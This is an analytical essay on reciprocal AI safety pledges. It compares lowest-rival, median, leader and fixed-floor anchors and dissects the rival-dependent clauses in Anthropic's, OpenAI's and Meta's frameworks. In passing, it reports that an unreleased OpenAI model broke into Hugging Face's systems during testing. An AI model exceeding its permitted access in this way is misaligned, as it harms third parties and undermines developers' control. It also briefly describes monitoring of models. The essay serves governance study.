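# Anchoring reciprocal AI safety commitments: the least careful rival, the industry median, the most careful firm or a fixed floor

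## What can a safety pledge be tied to?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for (help with building biological weapons, for example) and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in 2023. Twenty companies agreed to publish one under the Seoul AI summit commitments of May 2024, but eight still hadn't by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

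California's law SB 53 now requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write down their safety protocols and publish them. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch", which seems fair, because companies still largely choose how strict their protocols are. Some of their promises about strictness are now reciprocal commitments, meaning that they depend on what other companies do.

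### Why one firm's caution is a problem for that firm

In a hypothetical example, six haulage firms share the only road over a mountain pass. Tired drivers crash, and a bad crash closes the road to everybody for a month. Rest prevents crashes, but a resting driver delivers nothing. If one firm, Harrow, gives its drivers an hour's rest per shift, it alone loses that hour of deliveries, while all six firms benefit from the safer road. A rival that allows ten minutes also takes Harrow's impatient customers. Every firm can reason this way, and if they all do, the road becomes more dangerous than any of them wants.

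This is a collective action problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) uses Amanda Askell and colleagues' definition of such a problem as one in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it gains by defecting. People inside the AI companies describe their own position similarly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a petition asking the US government to back an international means of slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), their reason was that any laboratory that slowed down alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage.

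Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that choose how fast to do research. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each wants to win a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives early. When they race, they get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under one rule that binds all three. Gan attributes about 65 percent of the extra risk to the contest for the prize in the main scenario and 44 percent in a milder one, and the rest to the danger that each laboratory ignores. The fear of losing ground to a rival therefore seems to matter about as much as the ignored danger. The exact figures are unreliable because the inputs are illustrative assumptions and the model examines speed with safety effort held fixed.

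Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint lowers the risk much less than the same restraint by all three, and that a voluntary promise to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. But each laboratory in Gan's model chooses one pace and keeps to it, so none can make its restraint depend on how the others later behave. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and adjust, and mutual restraint can survive without government help if the shared danger is high enough. Reciprocal pledges are an attempt to sustain restraint in this way.

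### What the promise depends on

A company can make an unconditional promise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow, but Anthropic's promise did not depend on that. Harrow's equivalent would be to promise every driver an hour's rest, whatever its rivals did.

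A company can also make its promise depend on what its own model can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the standard example. If a model could walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get such help from it, and must delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Harrow's equivalent would be a longer break for any driver on a night shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes if-then commitments as a key part of safety frameworks. Several developers acted on theirs in 2025, applying stronger safeguards as a precaution when they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

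A promise can also depend on what rivals do. For example, Harrow could promise to rest its drivers for an hour as long as the other firms do something similar. Only this kind of pledge is reciprocal. An AI company's pledge is reciprocal if what the company owes would change when its rivals' behavior changed but its own models and everything else stayed the same.

A pledge's dependence on rivals can be easy to miss because it can be in the small print. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise away key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, although many readers took the framework for a binding vow. Meta's dependence on rivals is even less visible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Meta promises to stop development only where a model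 would "uniquely enable" a threat, which depends partly on what other developers have already released. Risk measured this way is called marginal risk, the risk a firm adds to what other developers' systems already impose.

### The four anchors

A reciprocal pledge needs an anchor, which is a reference point among the rivals. Suppose Harrow's five rivals give their drivers 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60 minutes of rest a shift. The minutes represent a firm's level of care, meaning the overall strength of its safeguards.

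With a lowest-rival anchor, Harrow's pledge drops to 10 minutes, the time given by the least careful firm on the road. Such a rule usually allows a firm to do less, so Harrow could still give an hour, but its pledge would no longer oblige it to.

With a median anchor, Harrow matches the middle firm, at 30 minutes. Two rivals are laxer than that and two are stricter.

With a leader anchor, Harrow matches the most careful firm, at 60 minutes, and if that firm goes to 75 Harrow has to follow.

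Under an absolute floor, Harrow picks a figure, say 25 minutes, and gives its drivers at least that much rest whatever anyone else does. It owes them 25 minutes even if all five rivals abolish rest, and still only 25 if all five move to an hour. A floor on its own is therefore not reciprocal. It belongs with the other three anchors because a drafter can choose it instead of them or put it underneath one of them. For example, Harrow could promise to match the median and never to go below 25 minutes.

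### What else the drafter has to settle

The anchor means little until the drafter specifies the reference group, the firms whose conduct counts. If Harrow counts only its three largest rivals, and they allow 30, 45 and 60 minutes of rest, the lowest figure rises from 10 to 30 and the median from 30 to 45, while the highest stays the same. If two newcomers that allow no rest start using the road and Harrow counts them, the median drops to 20 even though no existing firm has changed anything. An AI company must likewise decide whether to count developers abroad and developers a year behind the leading ones.

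Rivals' conduct can also serve two purposes in a pledge. It can be the trigger, which determines whether the pledge applies, and it can set the level of care the pledge then requires. The trigger and the level can have different anchors. Suppose Harrow announces, "Once every rival rests its drivers for at least 20 minutes, we will match the best of them." The level depends on the most careful rival, but the trigger depends on the least careful one. On the figures above, the firm at 10 minutes prevents the pledge from taking effect, even though the pledge sounds tied to the most careful firm.

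Some pledges set a condition for releasing a company but no standard of care that applies afterwards. One example is the "escape clause" that the Carnegie Endowment piece suggests early voluntary commitments could include. It would let a company stop keeping the commitments if someone who does not keep them is close to building more capable models.

A pledge must also specify what its level measures, and firms can take back elsewhere what they concede on that measure. Harrow's drivers could rest for the full hour and then speed. In Gan's model, when all three laboratories have to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they respond by racing harder, raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but a common rule on speed brings it down to 6 percent. Gan makes this point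 about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

A leader anchor can let the promise move both up and down, or only up. Suppose the 60-minute firm cuts its rest to 40 minutes, so that the most careful rival is now the one at 45. An ordinary leader anchor lets Harrow drop to 45, while an upward-only version holds it at 60. The upward-only version is much harder to erode but riskier to sign, because a rival's expensive mistake could become Harrow's permanent duty.

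Firms that worry about this can limit the burden. Harrow could promise to match the leader only where doing so would be no more burdensome for it than it was for the leader, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts roughly this kind of limit on one of its pledges about competitors. In AI the heaviest burden is often delay, so a promise to hold back a model until its safeguards match a rival's is a much bigger commitment than a promise to make a serious effort to catch up, even if the target level of safeguards is the same.

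Finally, somebody has to judge whether the trigger has occurred and whether the firm has reached the level. Nothing measures the overall strength of an AI company's safeguards the way onboard devices record a lorry driver's hours, and a company can be strong on security and weak on testing, so even ranking the rivals takes judgment. If the firm is the judge, it has an interest in the answer. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions about competitors hold, and will have to use its best judgment. An outside auditor or a regulator could judge instead, and the Carnegie Endowment piece predicts that the long-run success of if-then commitments will depend on both.

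### Two tests that pull apart

Two tests apply to any combination of these choices. The first is how well it resists ratcheting down, a series of reductions in care in which each firm justifies its own cut by an earlier cut elsewhere and nobody later reverses the cuts. A cut that Harrow makes in a bad winter and undoes in spring does not count. The second is the burden on the firm that makes the pledge, which includes expense, months of delay, lost customers, and lost influence over where the industry goes.

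No one design does best on both, because the feature that makes a pledge cheap also lets cuts spread. Harrow's cheapest promise lets it reduce rest as soon as a rival wins customers by doing so. But once Harrow cuts rest, every firm with a similar promise can point to that cut to justify its own. A promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do stops the chain at Harrow, but it costs Harrow most in the years when the others are least careful.

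The burden of a pledge also matters to people outside the firm, because a company can rewrite a voluntary pledge that has become too burdensome. Anthropic's earlier framework committed the company to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic replaced that framework in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that some of the safeguards it was considering for more capable models might be impossible without collective action, and cited a report by the research institute RAND that described the institute's highest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This argument suits a company that wants to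 keep building, but that does not make it wrong.

Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, gave weight to both tests when they assessed the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they write that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than commitments that a company will not follow in practice. They also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

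## What do AI developers' current pledges tie themselves to?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written clauses about rivals into their safety frameworks. Most of Anthropic's clauses create a duty when rivals are far behind or careful. OpenAI's main clause lets the company relax a duty when a rival is careless. Despite this difference, each company commits to the least when a careless rival has a model as dangerous as its own.

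### Anthropic's bar for a "highly capable" model

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets out a plan that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do. It also sets out more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. An appendix on competitors lists three scenarios with a promise for each. These promises are meant to keep Anthropic in line with the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

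Two of the three promises concern only "highly capable" models. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It is also met if AI progress doubles its earlier rate for reasons that probably include automated research, so that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year (nine times nine).

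Anthropic has adjusted this definition more than once. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic asked whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In July it decided that a large research speedup from AI tools would not count if other sources of progress slowed and the overall pace stayed level, because the trend might then continue rather than accelerate.

These adjustments affect the pledges about rivals, even though the two are in different parts of the document. If Anthropic makes the bar harder to clear, it postpones two of its three promises without changing their wording. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has cleared the bar.

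### A duty to wait while ahead

The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

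Under the industry recommendations, such an argument for a highly capable model should show that using or stealing the model would not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This covers even a team backed by a leading state and the developer's own staff, including the chief executive. The developer should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own, either because nobody has trained dangerous goals into it, deliberately or by accident, or for some other reason.

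Anthropic's duty under this pledge depends on its rivals' progress, not on how careful they are. A scrupulous company one month behind would release Anthropic from the duty, but a reckless one two years behind would not. The pledge is still reciprocal, because the duty changes with rivals' progress, but the level of care it requires is fixed rather than matched to any company's.

Anthropic promises to use up its lead on safety if it has to, but it does not promise to fall behind. It also set a stricter test for starting this duty than for ending it. The duty starts when there is "clear evidence" that no rival is close and ends when Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant, so a credible rumor of a rival's breakthrough might be enough to end it.

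One part of the fixed standard does depend on other developers' conduct. Anthropic expects highly capable models to need security at roughly level 4 on RAND's scale, but it would base the exact requirement on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to guard their models against one another, so better behavior by rivals lowers the level of care that Anthropic recommends. That seems reasonable, since a company that has accepted the same rules is less of a threat, and it gives companies a small reason to join. The requirement could fall only slightly, though, if the strongest attacker outside the regime is a hostile state.

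### A duty to match careful rivals

The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" is the closest to an ordinary bargain. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay as needed until it can.

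Suppose an inspector could score every company's safeguards from 0 to 100, and that 50 was enough to contain catastrophic risk. Three rivals with highly capable models score 55, 70 and 85. All three pass, so Anthropic has to match them, which most naturally means matching the best of them at 85, though the wording could also mean matching the group as a whole, at about 70. If the rival at 55 then cuts its safeguards to 45, this pledge no longer requires anything of Anthropic, even though the other two rivals haven't changed anything.

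The trigger therefore depends on the least careful rival, and the level probably depends on the most careful one. Harrow's offer had the same structure, in that Harrow would match the best firm once every rival allowed 20 minutes of rest.

One strength of the design is that, while the pledge is in force, its level can't fall below the containment standard, because every rival that counts has met that standard. Rivals who get slightly worse each year therefore can't pull Anthropic down to a very low level, but the whole duty disappears when the first of them drops below 50.

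A rival can cause this without cutting any safeguards. A new company could reach the frontier with weak safeguards. A company with excellent safeguards could also keep quiet about them, and its secrecy would have the same effect as carelessness because Anthropic would lack the strong evidence it needs. Anthropic could have written the opposite rule, under which it matched its careful rivals unless it had strong evidence that one of the others was careless. Under the rule it chose, the duty doesn't apply when Anthropic is unsure, even though it expects to be unsure often.

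The choice of reference group softens this somewhat, because it leaves out careless developers that are far from building a highly capable model. The many small companies with poor safeguards therefore can't release Anthropic from its pledge. The group doesn't exclude foreign companies or companies that release their models openly, and Anthropic doesn't define "soon".

These two pledges leave a gap. If Anthropic builds a highly capable model and nobody else is close, it has to wait until it has a strong safety argument. If others are close and all of them are demonstrably careful, it has to match them. But if others are close and even one is not demonstrably careful, neither pledge requires any delay. This may well be the most likely case, since one careless or secretive company is enough to produce it.

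Anthropic would still have its own plan to carry out. For highly capable models, it includes logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for trouble, and systematically testing its models' alignment. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research projects and a team of in-house testers who are better at breaking its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. These measures are substantial, but they are mostly things to do rather than a level of safety to reach, and Anthropic says it cannot on its own guarantee the safety level of AI this advanced.

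Anthropic does say that it broadly "expects to lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk. But if safeguards worsen across the industry, a company can weaken its own and still lead, so this expectation offers little protection when it would be most needed. Anthropic also writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It hasn't promised to pause in those cases, though it revised the policy in April 2026 partly to make clear that it might.

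### A duty to copy a better safeguard

"General upleveling" is the only one of the three scenarios that doesn't involve highly capable models, so it can apply today. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly more than Anthropic's own equivalent does. If Anthropic could introduce an equally good safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it must make "a significant effort" to match or beat the competitor's performance.

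This duty anchors Anthropic to the most careful firm on each safeguard separately. Anthropic might have to follow one company on security and another on monitoring, even if both were poor at everything else. One careful rival is enough to trigger the duty, whatever careless rivals do. In that respect it is much sturdier than the duty to match all careful rivals.

A real safeguard suggests how the cost condition might work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a new monitoring system for the company's own models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every piece of a word) it produces and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring uses about 20 percent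 as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Suppose Anthropic found this system significantly better than its own. It would have to make a serious effort to run something equally good if it could do so for about 20 percent, but it would have no such obligation if differences in its own systems pushed the figure to 60 percent, however effective the monitoring was. Anthropic doesn't say whether "effort or cost" includes lost customers or months of delay, which could easily exceed the computing bill.

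The duty also requires little. Anthropic says it will not necessarily delay development or deployment in this scenario, so it could release a model while still trying to catch up.

The policy has no provision for the competitor later dropping its safeguard, but another part of it partly covers this case. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in one of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, it must either keep its practice in line with the description or report the change. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. Anthropic would therefore probably keep a safeguard it had copied from a rival even after the rival dropped it, although it hasn't absolutely promised to.

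### When Anthropic relies on other companies' risks

The appendix on competitors only adds duties. Rivals can also make Anthropic's position easier, if it argues that its marginal risk is low.

Anthropic allows itself this argument under certain conditions. If it determines that systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, its Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In any case, Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

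The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must also explicitly approve the report.

The approval rule is a meaningful check because it puts the argument in front of people who don't run the company day to day, but it has two weaknesses. First, it applies only if someone decides that the role was major, and judgment calls about the policy belong to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose signatures would otherwise be enough. Second, Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model, so the board and the trust may be approving an argument about a model that is already in use.

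These rules also set no minimum. Anthropic does not have to remain more careful than the rival whose risks it cites, or keep its own contribution to the total risk below a set level. It only has to give an explanation and, in the more serious cases, get two more approvals.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's pledge was unconditional, though the company reserved the right to revise it if rivals were careless. Now its strongest duties begin only if rivals are either far behind or demonstrably careful. A careless rival could undermine either arrangement, but Anthropic no longer has to take the visible step of revising its pledge to escape those duties, because it can simply observe that the condition isn't met.

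Anthropic can publicly change any of these pledges without much difficulty. It needs the approval of its board, after consulting the trust, and it may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### OpenAI's permission to relax

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into three tracked categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

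A short clause headed "Marginal risk" deals with rivals. OpenAI foresees that another frontier developer might develop or release a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. In that event OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires of itself in the same capability area. It set four conditions:

1. It must be able to confirm rigorously that this has happened.
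2. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to back this up.

In the full text, the comparison in the fourth condition is with the careless developer whose conduct triggered the clause. This is easy to miss in the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where OpenAI promised only to "keep safeguards at a level more protective", without saying more protective than what. A reader could assume it meant the industry norm.

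On the invented scale used earlier, suppose OpenAI scores 70 on biological safeguards, two of its rivals score 55 and 85, and a third company releases a High system with a score of 20. OpenAI can't cite the company at 55 as justification once its own score is below 55, but it can cite the company at 20. The fourth condition would then let OpenAI go down to 21. The rival at 85 doesn't affect the result. This is a lowest-rival anchor plus a margin, and OpenAI hasn't said how large the margin has to be.

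The second condition is probably the stricter of the two in practice, and it might stop OpenAI well before 21. But it constrains OpenAI less the more damage the rival has already done. If the rival's system has already made a certain attack easy for anyone to carry out, weaker safeguards at OpenAI may add very little to the overall risk.

Other details narrow the clause. It permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards but doesn't require it to. A rival's carelessness about biology doesn't let OpenAI relax its cybersecurity safeguards. Because OpenAI must "keep" its safeguards above the rival's, it would have to raise them again if the company at 20 improved to 40. But the clause sets no date or event that would require OpenAI to return to 70.

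OpenAI's announcement mentioned only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the full clause also covers a rival that merely develops one. An unreleased model could therefore count, although OpenAI would find it much harder to confirm what safeguards it had.

OpenAI's internal procedure is lighter than Anthropic's. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, advises on safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The clause does not require board approval. However, OpenAI promises to stay more careful than the rival it cites, a promise missing from Anthropic's rules on marginal risk.

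Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, OpenAI's estimate of the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes public evidence about the safeguards on other companies' dangerous models. The four conditions do not apply to this ordinary review. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but it could give some weight to a rival's carelessness without announcing that it had adjusted its requirements.

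That possibility matters more because the starting level is vague, and outsiders who can't tell what OpenAI requires today will struggle to notice when it requires less. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 document, objects that this phrase could serve as the standard for any dangerous capability, and concludes that the framework isn't strong enough to constrain OpenAI much. Its author welcomes the clause on rivals, mainly for the promises to acknowledge a reduction and share information, but doesn't trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards above the other developer's.

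### Whether OpenAI's clause still applies

OpenAI has been planning to change the framework since August 2026. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach Critical capability in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was building. OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment, but didn't mention the clause on rivals.

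The new rules seem to have arrived piecemeal. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI gave early guidelines for the evidence it should have before continuing a training run, and said that it was still working on a framework to codify them. The headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, still use the Tracked Categories and the High and Critical levels. That suggests that the 2025 structure remained in use three months after the announcement. The clause on rivals has probably remained with it, though it may not survive the rewrite.

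The framework had one prominent test during this period. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra had become the first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, then judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It based its explanation on Astra's own capabilities and safeguards, and didn't invoke the clause or cite any rival's conduct as a reason to do less.

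OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, serves as its published protocol under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It contains no clause that ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of its rivals. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further measures. The closest thing to an anchor is the annual review, in which OpenAI promises to consider new industry best practices among other factors.

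The document written for regulators therefore does not mention matching a careless rival, while the voluntary framework permits it. OpenAI continues to use both. If it relaxed its safeguards under the voluntary framework, it would still have to keep the remaining risk within the acceptable levels set out in the regulatory document, although OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable.

### Thresholds that rivals can move

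A framework's definition of a dangerous model can make its commitments depend on rivals before any safeguard clause applies. Under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, each release by another company that enables the same threat makes Meta's model less likely to count as the unique cause. The framework might then require nothing of Meta, even if Meta has not relaxed any safeguards.

Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions compare a model with what was available in a fixed year. For its legal framework, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new biological or chemical weapons if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Because a rival's new release can't change what was available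 in 2021 or 2023, these definitions are much harder to weaken, and they place no burden on the company until its models become dangerous.

OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline keeps only the threshold for classifying a model as High from shifting. OpenAI can still classify a model as High and then use its clause on marginal risk to relax the safeguards that a High model requires.

The table classifies each of these clauses. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon are not in it, but their frameworks may still take rivals into account.

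| Clause | Trigger | Level of care | Reference group | Direction | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "in the lead" | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Fixed standard: a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | All competitors, judged by speed | Adds a duty | Delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
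| Anthropic, "competitors have strong safety measures" | Strong evidence that every rival in the group can argue that it has contained the risk (lowest-rival anchor) | The rivals' overall posture, probably the best one (leader anchor) | Rivals that have or will soon have a highly capable model | Adds a duty, which one laggard removes | None while the duty applies; delay as needed |
| Anthropic, "general upleveling" | Strong evidence that one rival has a significantly better safeguard | That rival's performance on that safeguard (leader anchor) | Any competitor | Up | Cost similar to the rival's or lower; no promise to delay |
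| Anthropic, marginal-risk rules | High industry-wide risk, and a decision that relies partly on other developers' risks | No set level; extra explanation, plus approval by board and trust if the reliance is major | Relevant competitors | Allows less care | None needed, since Anthropic may ignore the option |
| Anthropic, before version 3.0 | Other developers do not keep similar commitments | No set level; Anthropic could revise its commitments | Other developers | Down | None needed, for the same reason |
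| OpenAI, marginal-risk clause | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Above that rival's, with no meaningful increase in overall risk (lowest-rival anchor plus a margin) | One developer at a time | Down | None needed, since OpenAI may keep its safeguards |
| OpenAI, ordinary safeguard reviews | Other developers have deployed models past the thresholds | No set level; baseline risk is one factor | All other developers with such models | Probably down | None stated |
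| Meta, "uniquely enable" | Other developers' models do not already enable the threat | Stop development | Developers whose models enable the same threat | Duty shrinks as others release | Duty ends once the threat is no longer unique to Meta |

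## How does each anchor move as firms adjust to one another?

When several companies tie their safeguards to one another's, each adjustment changes what the others are adjusting to. This could well happen in AI. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly considered their risks relative to competitors' models.

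In a hypothetical example, five firms have care levels of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each firm sees every level accurately, obeys its rule and does no more than the rule requires.

### Where the firms settle

If all five firms match the lowest level in the industry, they settle at 2, and the firm that started at 10 gives up eight points of care. If they all match the median, they settle at 6, with two firms coming down and two going up. If they all match the highest level, they settle at 10.

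Under each rule, the firms settle in one round at a level that depends on a single firm's starting level. Under the median rule, all five would still settle at 6 if the two least careful firms started at 0 and 1 instead of 2 and 4. Under the lowest-level rule, the other four firms would still end at 2 even if they all started at 10.

Once all the firms take the same level of care, the lowest, median and highest levels are equal, so no firm has to move under any of those three rules. The rules differ again when a firm departs from that shared level.

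### How many firms it takes to move an anchor

Suppose all five firms are now at 6, and some of them drop to 0 and stay there whatever their rule requires.

Under the lowest-level rule, if one firm defects and drops to 0, the other four follow. Williams and colleagues warn that judging risk against competitors lets the least responsible company set the baseline for everyone, and they think a single defector could set off a rapid fall. A promise to stay slightly above the worst firm, like the one in OpenAI's clause, makes little difference. With a margin of one point, the four firms would fall to 1 instead of 0.

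Under the median rule, the anchor stays at 6 after two firms defect, because three of the five firms are still at 6. A third defection lowers it to 0. Under the highest-level rule, the anchor stays at 6 until all five firms have dropped.

The same reasoning works for any number of firms. Suppose there are *n* firms, ranked from most to least careful, and the anchor is the *k*-th highest level. The anchor is at or above a level *L* exactly when at least *k* firms are, so it falls below *L* only when at least *n* − *k* + 1 firms are below *L*.

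For the five firms, this gives:

| Anchor | *k* | Where 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 settle | Firms needed to pull it down | Firms needed to pull it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Second highest | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Second lowest | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Lowest level | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last two columns always add up to *n* + 1, which is six here. If a drafter chooses an anchor that can withstand one more defector, then one fewer firm is needed to pull it up. Moving up the table therefore protects against careless rivals but increases exposure to rivals that have very high standards or falsely claim to have them.

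Suppose again that everyone is at 6, and one firm announces that it has reached 10 when it hasn't. Under the highest-level rule, the other four have to spend whatever it takes to reach 10, a level no firm has ever achieved. Under the median rule, even two such announcements would leave the required level at 6, and under the lowest-level rule it would rise only if all five firms made one.

The median looks especially steady in this example because the firms start level. When they are spread out, one firm can move it. If the firm at 8 in the original line-up drops to 0, the levels become 10, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the median falls from 6 to 4. However careless that firm becomes, it can't push the median below 4, because the firm at 4 is now the middle one. Engineers who combine readings from networks of machines value the median for a similar reason. According to *When Is Distributed Nonlinear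 Aggregation Private* (2026), a few extreme values don't dominate it as they can dominate an average.

### When a firm looks only at its rivals

So far, each firm has counted itself as part of the industry, but real pledges tend to leave the firm itself out. Anthropic promises to match "these competitors", and OpenAI compares itself with "the other AI developer". Leaving the firm out changes some of the results.

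The order in which firms move matters most for the leader anchor. In the original line-up, the firm at 10 has rivals at 8, 6, 4 and 2, so a promise to match its most careful rival requires only 8. If it moves first, it can drop to 8 without breaking its promise. The most careful rival of every other firm is then at 8, so the firms at 6, 4 and 2 rise to that level and all five end at 8.

The order of moves determines whether this happens. If the firm at 8 moves first, it rises to 10, and the top two firms then keep each other there. If all five move at once, the leader drops to 8 while the others climb to 10, and in the next round the leader has to climb back to 10. The first order may be the most likely in practice, because a company can remove a safeguard faster than its rivals can build one.

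A leader anchor of this kind therefore obliges the followers to catch up but lets the leader drop to the level of the firm in second place. The size of that drop depends on the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33, so on those scores the leader could have dropped by only one point. A company with a long lead in safety could drop much further.

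The median rule also becomes more fragile, since two defectors, a number it previously withstood, can now pull the other firms toward zero. If two of the five firms at 6 drop to 0, each of the remaining three sees rivals at 6, 6, 0 and 0. With an even number of rivals, the usual median is halfway between the middle two, which is 3, so the three firms drop to 3. Each then sees rivals at 3, 3, 0 and 0 and drops to 1.5, and the decline continues toward zero.

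*Community Consensus* (2023) describes a similar limit in computer networks. Its median system can handle *f* malicious members only if every member has at least 2*f* + 1 neighbors. By this rule, a firm with four rivals can cope with one bad rival, which requires three neighbors, but not with two, which requires five. A median pledge can largely avoid the problem by counting the firm itself or by using the higher of the two middle levels.

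The lowest-rival anchor has a quirk that mirrors the leader's. If the firm at 2 must match its least careful rival and moves first, it has to rise to 4, and all five firms end at 4. But this requires the least careful firm to sign the pledge and act on it before anyone else does, and the rule must oblige firms to match their rival rather than permit them to.

### Slow erosion

A level can also fall without anyone defecting. Suppose all five firms are at 10, and in each round every firm tries to match its reference but lands 5 percent below it. The firms might be cutting corners, or reading an ambiguous standard in their own favor.

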